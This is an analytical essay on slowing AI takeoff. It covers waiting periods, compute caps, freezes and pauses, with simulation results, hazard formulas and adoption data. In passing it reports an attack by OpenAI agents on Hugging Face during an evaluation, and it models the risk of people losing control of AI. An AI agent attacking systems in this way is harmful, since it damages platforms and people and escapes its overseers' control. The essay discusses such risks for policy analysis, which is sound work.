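Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known proposal. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly through its growing ability to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities would help greatly if companies spent it on alignment.

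In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose AI's benefits. Amodei proposed a speed limit instead, in a passage that Häggström quotes at length. He considers it unremarkable that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make calculations on their chips more efficient, but he thinks a model that builds its successor without human involvement would be dangerous. He uses a waiting period to separate the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experimental version of this rule.

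Such a rule acts directly on the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. It points out that the effect is larger if takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule.

### What the simulations assume

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, simulated a 60-to-90-day waiting period that starts in January 2027. He assumed that it covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he acknowledged is generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so companies could use smaller upgrades immediately. The real delay would probably be shorter as a result. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumed that Anthropic's experiment continues throughout takeoff.

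*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same takeoff model. Similar results from the two simulations therefore help check the calculations but add little evidence about the real world. Both simulations depend heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research.

The baseline is always a forecast in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a company would have tested a new model for 20 days before using it even without a rule, a 60-day waiting period adds only 40 days. Computing power keeps growing on its usual schedule. The dates hold for the whole industry only if every leading company follows the rule, because a rival that didn't could reach the milestone first.

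### How far a wait moves each milestone

During a waiting period, human researchers keep working, experiments and training continue, and the company can use its older models for research. It loses only the extra help its newest model would have given. The table shows how much later each milestone arrives. The figures for SAR (full automation of AI research) and TED-AI (automation of nearly all white-collar work) are Lifland's medians, which come from wide distributions. The figures for superintelligence are Gould and Bostock's.

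| Waiting period | SAR | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The rule delays superintelligence by more than twice the length of a single wait because it applies to every new model. But each wait adds less than its full length to the delay. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

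Suppose a new model would make research m times as fast. During a wait of W days, the company works at the old speed, and the new model would have needed only W/m days for the same work. The wait therefore costs

W(1 − 1/m)

days. With m = 1.5, a 60-day wait costs 20 days, and six such models in a row cost 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the six models cost 28 days. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84. He assumes, as a concession to Anthropic, that all progress stops during the waits. In this example it continues at two-thirds of the new speed, so the company loses only a third as much time.

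The total also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how many models the company trains. The expression 1 − 1/m is never larger than ln m, and the logarithms of successive speed-ups add up. If better AI has made research S times as fast since the rule began, the total delay is at most

W ln S

The same limit applies if AI improves continuously instead of in steps. By the time AI has made research 10 times as fast, the rule has delayed progress by at most 2.3 times the length of the wait, and a further tenfold speed-up adds at most the same delay again. Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay is 2.6 times the 14-day wait. By this formula, AI would have to make research at least 14 times as fast by the time of superintelligence, a modest requirement for AI that far beyond the best human researchers.

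The forecast date for TED-AI moves more than the date for SAR because TED-AI comes later, after more waits. If SAR arrives in 2027 as forecast, a rule that starts in January will be in force for only months before then. After SAR, AI does all the research and improves faster, so a 60-day-old model is also further behind the newest one.

Waiting periods therefore lengthen takeoff. Going by the medians, a 60-to-90-day wait adds about 1.5 to 3 months between SAR and TED-AI, and a 14-day wait adds about two weeks. If A and B in the running example are SAR and TED-AI, and the longer wait has the same effect there, A arrives 2 months late and B arrives 3.5 to 5 months late, so takeoff lasts 13.5 to 15 months instead of 12.

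### Is the wait long enough?

Gould and Bostock object that Amodei's proposals wouldn't gain the year or two he hopes for. Their results also suggest that longer waits have diminishing returns. A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 times its length, but a 60-day wait by only 2.1 times. A longer wait slows AI progress more, so the older model falls less far behind during each wait than it would at full speed. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would take a wait of about 174 days, but the ratio falls as waits get longer, so the wait would probably have to be longer.

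Lifland also welcomes the waiting period but recommends a longer one. This objection applies most strongly to Anthropic's 14 days and less to the proposed law, which would start at 60 to 90 days and could be raised by the agency to six months or more.

Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. The simulations don't settle this dispute. If OpenAI kept using its newest models immediately, a longer wait at Anthropic would delay Anthropic's milestones by months but might hardly change when the first company reached them.

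A waiting period could block the training of models as well as their use. Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would let a company keep training a model during its wait but use it only for safety tests. She decided against blocking training of the next version, partly because this would create an algorithmic overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the wait, and the company could use all of them once training resumed.

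### A six-week delay to one training run

Anthropic has also taken a voluntary step of this second kind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company has postponed pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research and development continues. In Lifland's simulation, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

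The delay is so short because most of the work continues. Researchers can keep testing algorithms, and the company can keep improving its existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it will use better methods than it would have in November, so the new model should need less training to reach a given level of ability. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 means losing about 5% to 7% of six weeks' progress. The true share could be higher if some abilities can only come from a newly pretrained model.

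If the company and its suppliers stopped everything for six weeks, SAR and TED-AI would both arrive six weeks late, a fixed delay. Stopping that much is hard. In the strictest option from the AI Futures Project, companies have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so they can't train frontier models. Even then, people could find cheaper ways to run models, companies could use training data they had generated before the pause, and chip factories would keep producing.

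The six-week delay is three times as long as Anthropic's waiting period, but in the simulation it has only about a tenth of the effect of the waiting period, which delays TED-AI by four weeks. The six-week delay happens once, before most of the acceleration, and doesn't reduce AI's help with research, whereas the waiting period repeatedly reduces that help, including in the months when AI helps most.

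### Compute caps

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the compute used for AI development, which both people and AI need. The cap covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI systems that help with any of this. Companies can still serve customers, do safety research and buy more chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

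In Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap, capabilities research uses 64% of all computing power. A 15% cap cuts that share by a factor of 4.3. If research speed is proportional to the computing power available for it, the cap at first acts like a stretch, making progress take 4.3 times as long.

But the company's total computing power keeps growing. At the 180% a year in Bodkin's model, 15% of the total exceeds the original 64% after about 17 months. Write T for the year in which the uncapped company reaches a milestone and T′ for the year in which the capped company does. Both need the same cumulative research, so

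2.8^T′ − 1 = 4.3 × (2.8^T − 1)

A milestone due after six months arrives about 10 months late, and one due after a year arrives about 13 months late. For milestones further away, the delay levels off near 17 months. The cap therefore acts like a slower growth rate at first and gradually comes to act like a fixed delay. In the running example, A arrives in year 3.3 and B in year 4.4, so takeoff lasts 1.1 years, hardly longer than without the cap.

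If SAR arrives in 2027, as forecasters expect, this simple calculation comes close to Larsen and Dean's figure, but its main assumption may be too strong. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for R&D compute, a milestone due after a year would arrive only about 8 months late. But that exponent applies when research labour stays constant, and a cap would also leave less compute for running AI researchers.

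A rule that requires companies to do more safety research is not necessarily a friction on takeoff, because its effect depends on where they get the computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, takeoff ends later if the extra computing power for safety comes from capability research, but the capability dates don't change if it comes from customers.

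Under the AI Futures Project's earlier version of a cap, a company that has fully automated its coding must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities. Because much safety research also helps make AI more capable, the forecasters assume that it advances capabilities by as much as another 5% would, so they simulate the rule as a 10% share.

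A cap could also partly undermine itself, because a company that moves computing power from research to customers could spend the extra revenue on more chips. The 15% left for research would then be a share of a larger total, and the delay would be shorter than with a fixed growth rate.

### Caps, waiting periods and freezes compared

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) compares compute caps with two restrictions on which models may do AI research. A lag of X months, which is another name for a waiting period, requires a company to use models that are X months old, or at most as capable as those it trained X months ago. A freeze bars models above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research, however old they are.

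A freeze puts a ceiling on the AI that does the research. Companies can keep training better models, but these can't make research any faster, so growth becomes steady instead of accelerating. A ban on training models above a certain level would instead put a ceiling on how capable new models can be.

The table compares the restrictions using the earlier equation x′ = x², in which the growth rate equals the current level of AI, again starting from x = 1. A cap that halves research speed changes the equation to x′ = x²/2. With a three-month waiting period, the growth rate equals the level of AI three months earlier, so x′(t) = x(t) · x(t − 0.25). With a freeze at x = 2, the growth rate rises to 2 and stays there. The table gives times in years and leaves out the growth of computing power.

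| | Reaches x = 2 | Reaches x = 10 | Reaches x = 100 | From x = 10 to x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Cap that halves research speed | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| Three-month waiting period | 0.62 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 0.31 |
| Freeze at x = 2 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 2.46 | 1.15 |

The cap adds half a year before x = 2 but only about a month between x = 10 and x = 100. The waiting period adds about six weeks before x = 2 and almost three months between x = 10 and x = 100. The freeze adds no time at first but more than a year to the last stage. The AI Futures Project's simulations show a similar pattern. Constant shares of computing power add most of their extra time at relatively low levels of capability, whereas a lag allows faster progress early on and slower progress later. The forecasters consider this a drawback of constant shares, because they think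 time is more valuable late in takeoff.

Lifland and Dean nevertheless think caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, even if AI still does little of it. Ideally, they would combine a cap, for its immediate effect, with a lag or freeze, for its long-term benefits. If one is much easier to achieve politically, they would push for that one.

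Combining a waiting period with a cap also makes sense in the simple model, since they slow different parts of takeoff. The combination would also protect against being wrong about the feedback loop. If AI contributes less to research than the forecasters think, a waiting period does little, but a cap still takes away computing power that human researchers need. If AI contributes more, the waiting period becomes more effective while growth in chips makes a constant cap less effective. A regulator could also lower the cap over time to keep it from becoming a fixed delay.

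Amodei sees more promise in blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved enough. Lifland disagrees. A forecaster can treat such a rule as a temporary ceiling, and how long it lasts depends on the safety work. If a company reaches the threshold in year 2 but doesn't meet the conditions until year 2.5, the rule delays it by up to half a year. There is no delay if it has met them by year 2. Estimating the delay therefore also requires forecasting how quickly safety research advances.

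## What the choice changes for warning time and risk

Takeoff forecasts matter partly because people use them to estimate how long they have to make AI safe. Preparation time is the time before takeoff begins at milestone A, and response time is the time between A and B. In the running example, the frictionless forecast leaves 2 years to prepare and 1 year to respond. A fixed delay of one year and a stretch of k = 1.5 both move A to year 3, which adds a year of preparation. The delay leaves response time at 1 year, while the stretch increases it to 1.5 years.

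Before A, a government can hire inspectors and a company can secure its data centres. Nobody can study the AI systems that takeoff will produce until after A, and then they have to keep up with AI progress. Suppose a legislature needs 15 months to react to something it learns only at A. Its law takes effect three months after B under the delay, but three months before B under the stretch.

### A constant hazard

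More time to respond is also more time in danger. Suppose that between A and B there is a constant hazard of 10% a year of an irreversible catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI. (A hazard is the rate at which something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet.) Over L years the hazard adds up to H = 0.1 × L, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

This gives about 9.5% for the delay, where L = 1, and 13.9% for the stretch, where L = 1.5. The frictionless forecast also gives 9.5%, so on these assumptions the delay's extra year of preparation doesn't change the result.

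The comparison depends on the danger ending at B. If the 10% hazard continued after B, people would face it from year 3 onwards in both cases, so the risk up to any date after both takeoffs ended would be the same. If the hazard rose to 30% a year at B, the risk by year 5 would be 33% under the delay and 26% under the stretch, because the stretch postpones B. The calculation leaves out risks before A, such as criminals using weaker AI, and any benefit from what people do with the extra time.

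### When learning makes the longer takeoff safer

Now let safety research reduce the hazard at a rate m per year, starting at A. The total becomes

H = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−mL)) / m

This still rises with L, however large m is. The longer takeoff includes the same first year, then adds a half-year that is less dangerous but still carries some risk, so with this kind of hazard no rate of learning makes the longer takeoff safer.

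The result can change if more capable AI is more dangerous, because a stretch gives people longer to learn before the dangerous levels arrive. Take the level that AI reaches a fraction v of the way through takeoff. The stretched takeoff spends 1.5 times as long around that level but reaches it v/2 years later after A, so the danger there changes by a factor of

1.5 × e^(−mv/2)

The factor is below 1 if m is above about 0.81/v. Learning therefore has to halve the hazard about every 10 months for the last levels before B, and about every 5 months for levels halfway through. At A itself, no rate of learning is enough.

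Some of the danger may also come from advancing rather than from waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model is in use, from step hazard, which comes with each gain in capability. Training a stronger model with unknown properties carries step hazard however long people wait. A slower takeoff has the same steps, so it adds no step hazard, and anything people learn in the meantime makes the steps safer.

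Suppose half of the 10% is step hazard, spread evenly over takeoff. Then

H = (0.05 + 0.05/L) × (1 − e^(−mL)) / m

and the stretch becomes safer than the delay once m exceeds about 1.17, which means the hazard halves at least every 7 months. If the hazard before any learning also rises ninefold between A and B, the break-even rate falls to about 0.74, or a halving every 11 months.

Nobody has measured the real rate. Gan uses 1.03 per year, which lies between these two values. At that rate, which takeoff is safer depends on how steeply the danger rises.

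### Gan's model of a company's computing power

At full speed, the company in Gan's compute model gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. AI goes from Automated Coder to TED-AI in 18 months, and there is a 75% probability that people lose control of it along the way. Half of the hazard is state hazard, and three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

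The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as examples. It also guessed that capping each company's risk could reduce the 75% to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and chooses the learning rate to match. The results therefore follow from these judgements and are not independent evidence about the risk.

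In the model, slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each capability level arrives, but it also exposes people to state hazard for longer at each level. At the allocation Gan examines, the first effect reduces hazard more than five times as much as the second increases it. Moving a unit of computing power into safety research therefore reduces the hazard 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. Taking it from customers would reduce the hazard more if safety research were less than 16.3% as productive as Gan assumes. A month of safety research at the usual share would then remove less than about 1.4% of later hazard, instead of 8.3%.

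Slowing down looks so favourable partly because computing power doubles every six months. If the company halves the share that goes to capability research, progress at a given level is 29% slower at the start but only about 10% slower at the end, because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later levels. Takeoff lasts 22.1 months, compared with 25.5 if computing power didn't grow. By the model's formulas, 3.7 of the 4.1 extra months come before AI is halfway through the capability range. The company therefore gains time mostly while its AI is relatively safe, then goes through the dangerous levels with more knowledge but at close to full speed. A uniform slowdown would lengthen the dangerous part by the same proportion as the safe part.

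Gan's main figures, however, involve almost no slowdown. Gan assumes that customers can lose at most about two months of the service they would normally get during takeoff. Within that limit, the best plan that leaves capability research alone reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% if the full-speed risk is 25%. The plan moves computing power from customers to safety research, whose share of the total starts at more than a third and falls back to 5% by the middle of the capability range. Spreading the same loss of service evenly over takeoff reduces the 75% risk only to 58%, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

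Allowing the company to slow capability research as well lowers the 51% risk by less than one percentage point. This option matters much more if customers can give up six times as much. Plans that leave capability research alone then still have a 30% risk, while plans that also slow it get down to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers couldn't use the chips that become free when takeoff ends. These plans delay milestones by about three to five months at most.

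All these figures assume that the danger ends at TED-AI, for example because an AI that people still control helps to align its successors. In one variant, the danger continues after that point and declines only as safety knowledge grows. A plan with constant shares and the original limit on lost services then has a 99% probability of catastrophe. This assumption therefore affects the risk far more than any of the differences between plans.

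### Early or late in takeoff

Gan's paper on risk ceilings compares extra time at different stages. If a company pauses and then repeats exactly the path it would have followed, every later milestone moves by the same amount, as with a fixed delay. For a short pause, the cumulative hazard saved per month is

(learning rate × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of takeoff this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls during takeoff and becomes negative shortly before month 16 of 18. By then the company's current model is itself dangerous, and little later hazard is left to reduce.

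Bostrom (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers can work only on its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with research, so he expects a burst of safety progress that lasts weeks or months and then fades. In many of his scenarios, the best choice is to pause at that point for months or a few years, and in some it is to reach AGI sooner than by default. The AI Futures Project also places more value on time late in AI development, because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance.

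Gan tests a version of this argument. If safety research becomes three times as productive over takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to about month 9. But waiting until then improves the result by only three percentage points.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a company can safely hold a very capable model while studying it. In Bostrom's basic model, the catastrophe comes from launching AGI, so a pause before launch adds no risk from AI. In Gan's model, the danger continues during a pause. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, which suggests that keeping a model away from customers does not by itself make a pause safe.

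Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of disease or old age during a long wait. Anyone who gives weight to future generations too has reason to accept longer delays than he recommends.

### An extra year or two

Amodei thinks an extra year or two to prepare "before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk, but his reasoning doesn't apply equally to every year before that point. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

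Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development, so at least part of the extra time would fall within takeoff, between the first models worth studying (A) and the first that could cause a catastrophe (B). A one-year fixed delay gives him none of that time, because A and B stay one year apart. He would need a stretch of k = 2, or a slowdown that begins at A. The waiting periods he proposes add time between A and B, though far less than a year in the simulations. If A is instead a later milestone, such as SAR, today's models are already worth studying and a delay before A would also serve his purpose.

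Lifland thinks a year or two is not nearly enough to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and expects that many years of slowdown are necessary. The United States doesn't have a lead of many years over China, so he thinks such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after a complete halt in the United States. It concludes that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but years and potentially decades through an agreement.

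Gan's formula for a pause at the start of takeoff shows how both views could be right. With a learning rate of m = 1.03 per year and an initial hazard of 0.028 per year, a delay of D years gives

H = (0.028/m) × (1 − e^(−mD)) + 1.386 × e^(−mD)

where the first term is the danger during the wait and the second is what remains of the full-speed hazard. The last column of the table halves m and leaves everything else the same.

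| Delay at the start of takeoff | Risk at Gan's learning rate | Risk at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% |
| 2 years | 18% | 41% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% |

One or two years reduce the risk greatly, as Amodei says, but still leave it well above very small. Gan fitted the learning rate to the 40% figure, which is a judgement, and extrapolated the rest of that column from it. The four-year figures are probably too optimistic because they assume that safety research never runs out of easy problems. If it does, making the risk very small would take even longer, which strengthens Lifland's case for an international agreement.

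## Telling a delay from a slowdown in data

If milestone A was due in year 2 and arrives in year 3, the lateness could come from a fixed delay of D = 1, a stretch of k = 1.5, or a mixture, such as k = 1.25 with a delay of half a year. These explanations put milestone B, originally due in year 3, in year 4, year 4.5 and year 4.25 respectively, but we can't tell which is right from A's arrival date alone.

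### Two dates for two unknowns

With both a stretch and a delay, a milestone that was due in year s arrives in year D + k·s. A second milestone provides a second equation, which is enough to solve for both unknowns:

k = (B observed − A observed) / (B forecast − A forecast)

D = A observed − k × (A forecast)

If A arrives after 3.5 years and B after 4.75, the observed gap is 1.25 years, compared with a forecast gap of 1 year, so k = 1.25. The stretch accounts for 2.5 of the 3.5 years before A, which leaves D = 1 year.

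The method needs accurate dates, but two careful observers could easily date a milestone such as the full automation of AI research several months apart. If each observed date has an independent error of 3 months (0.25 years), the gap between them has an error of √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 years. The forecast gap is 1 year, so the error on k is also about 0.35. The error on D is about 0.9 years, because A's forecast date of year 2 doubles any error in k. With k = 1.25 ± 0.35 and D = 1 ± 0.9, the data fit a pure delay (k = 1) and don't rule out a pure stretch (D = 0).

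Adding milestones between A and B barely improves the estimate of k. Three extra ones, evenly spaced and dated equally well, reduce the error only to 0.32. Using milestones further apart helps much more, since doubling the forecast gap between them halves the error.

Early milestones are especially useful because by the time B arrives, it is too late to plan for takeoff. A milestone due in year 1 would arrive in year 2 under the one-year delay and in year 1.5 under the stretch of 1.5, so a forecaster could see the difference a year or more before A. This works only if the friction was present from the start, so it would miss a slowdown that begins at A.

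A third milestone also tests the method, because some combination of D and k will fit any two dates. In the example, a milestone due in year 4 should arrive in year 6. If it arrives much later, the friction probably grows with AI's abilities, as the friction from weaker feedback does.

Even a precise estimate of k doesn't identify the cause of the stretch. A one-year delay inside the feedback loop produced a stretch of 1.76 earlier, but a research process that ran 1.76 times slower would produce the same stretch. The dates also can't distinguish a friction from a mistake in the frictionless forecast. If the model should have predicted a gap of 1.25 years, then nothing stretched the takeoff, and A was only 1.5 years late.

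### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

This rule of thumb fits a fixed delay of 0 to 12 months and a stretch by a factor of 1 to 3 equally well. A forecast of two years would become 2 to 3 years with the delay and 2 to 6 with the stretch. In the running example, B could come as late as year 4 with the delay or year 9 with the stretch. Checking the same leaders' predictions for one and two years ahead would help show which fits better, but Todd's rule covers only one horizon.

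Some evidence counts against the upper end of the stretch. Todd says the world has moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an aggressive forecast with a longer horizon, which corresponds to a k of only 1.1 to 1.4. But *AI 2027* is not a forecast by company leaders, so its record is an imperfect substitute for theirs.

Most other people underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it the most, while AI experts did better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one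 in September 2026.

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, include two milestones, so we can roughly apply the method above. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. If we treat these as the same two levels and take 2030 to mean the start of that year, the forecast gap was 36 months and the observed gap was 9, which gives k = 0.25. The first milestone came after 4 months, a quarter of the 16 he forecast, so D is about zero. AI went through this range about four times as fast as Todd expected. Moving both forecast dates 12 months earlier to match the first milestone would still have put the second more than two years too late.

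Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also treated a rise in test scores from 10% to 12% as similar to one from 2% to 4%, when a doubling to 20% would have been the better comparison. Comparing dates avoids this second problem, because the date when AI reaches a score doesn't depend on the scale used to plot it.

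"Almost everyone" may be too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose median forecasts were mostly good. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where they were 20 percentage points too low. When the forecasts missed, AI had again progressed faster than expected.

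These results are a reason not to add frictions by habit. Superforecasters' estimates probably already allow for some friction, so adding another year would count it twice, and the estimates were too slow to begin with. Company leaders' timetables are closer to frictionless forecasts, and a modest correction would have improved them. This applies mainly to forecasts of AI capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Slow adoption may well be part of the reason.

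### Late arrival and lower use

Comparing countries can avoid errors in the frictionless forecast, because all countries face the same technology. If one country adopts it later or uses it less than another, the difference comes from something local. Comin and Mestieri used this approach on 25 technologies, from the spinning spindle to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries.

They plot how much of a technology each country uses, on a logarithmic scale and relative to the size of its economy. The curves have similar shapes but different positions. A curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later in that country, which is a fixed delay. It lies lower if the country uses the technology less intensively, even long after it arrived.

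What separates the two shifts is that the curves bend. After allowing for income and common trends, the logarithm of use in Comin and Mestieri's model rises in proportion to

ln(years since the technology arrived)

This grows by about 10% a year when the technology has been in the country for 10 years, but by only 2.5% a year after 40 years. Suppose two countries use equally many tractors per dollar of output, but growth in tractor use is slowing quickly in the first and is nearly steady in the second. Tractors then arrived recently in the first country, where farmers took them up intensively, and long ago in the second, where farmers use them lightly.

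Once a curve has become a straight line, data from that stage alone again can't distinguish a delay from a loss of level. Most of the implausible estimates come from cases where the data don't include the bend. Comin and Mestieri discard the implausible and imprecise estimates, which leaves 65% of their country-technology pairs.

The method also assumes that a given technology's curve bends the same way in every country. A test that let the bend differ between countries could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases.

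On average, a technology took 42 years from its invention to reach a country. The average country then used it 47% as intensively as Western countries did. The table shows how these two frictions changed, using the values that the fitted trends imply for technologies invented in 1820 and in 1983, the date used for the internet.

| Year of invention | Typical delay, Western countries | Typical delay, other countries | Use in other countries, relative to Western |
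|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The difference in delay between Western and other countries shrank from about four decades to a few years, while the difference in use grew. The internet spread faster than the trend, with an average delay of 6 years. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the changes in delay and use widen the income gap between the two groups of countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival explains much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and lower use explains the widening in the twentieth.

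This history suggests that an AI forecast for poorer countries needs more than a short delay. Recent technologies have arrived in these countries only a few years late, but the larger difference has been in how much people use them. A forecaster who looked only at arrival would conclude that these countries will soon catch up. The sizes of these gaps may be different for AI. AI that people reach through phones they already own needs less new equipment than railways did, but AI that runs factories may need much more.

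### AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI, such as chatbots, and publishes averages for the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The 2025 figures come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

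| Period | Global North | Global South | South relative to North |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 56% |

The gap that Microsoft describes as widening grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. All three frictions can produce a constant ratio. A fixed delay does so if use grows exponentially, and a stretch does so if use grows in a straight line from a common start, here with k ≈ 1.8. A permanently lower level of use produces a constant ratio whatever the shape of the curve.

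If the whole difference is a delay, it must be longer than a year, because the Global South is still well below the 23% that the Global North had reached in the first half of 2025. The Global North has added about 5 percentage points a year since then, while the Global South has been adding less than 3. Growth in the Global South after it passes 23% would provide a test, because it should rise to about 5 points a year if the difference is purely a delay, but stay at a little over half of the Global North's growth at the same time if use is permanently lower. At its present pace, the Global South won't reach 23% until late 2028.

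Measurement errors could also look like lower use. According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), Microsoft starts from activity on its own products and adjusts for how many people have computers and how much they use phones instead. If the adjustment for phones is too small in poorer countries, those countries' curves will be too low by a constant factor. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also notes limited coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

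Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the second quarter of 2026 is 33.0%, while the national surveys behind Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August. These figures differ by a factor of 1.8, as much as those for the Global North and South do in Microsoft's data. A forecaster should therefore compare growth within one data series, not levels from different ones.

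The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use AI. In the Harvard surveys, 40.5% of American workers used AI for their jobs, but it was in use during only 5.3% of all work hours. If these workers have average hours, that is about 13% of their time. They saved time equal to 2.1% of all hours worked. Many American workplaces therefore use AI, but it does not yet do much of the work, so a forecast of its impact based on the 40.5% would be far too high.

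Low use today could still be the result of users having started recently. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, over time. A country whose users started later would have lower use per person for a while, even if it eventually caught up completely. To tell a delay from a slowdown, researchers would have to compare users in different countries after the same number of months using AI.

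Some of the difference may well last. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor connectivity, missing skills and weak management among the obstacles to adoption in developing countries. These obstacles can keep use low long after people have access. But governments and companies can remove them, so they don't prove that the difference is permanent.

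### Recognising a ceiling

A ceiling is the hardest friction to identify, because in early data it resembles a short delay or doesn't appear at all. On the S-shaped curve used earlier for deployment, the growth rate at a level of use f is

(6/T) × (1 − f/c)

so it falls in a straight line as use rises and reaches zero at the ceiling c. With T = 15 years, the growth rates are:

| Share of tasks automated | Annual growth, no ceiling | Annual growth, 75% ceiling |
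|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 35% |
| 20% | 32% | 29% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 70% | 12% | 3% |

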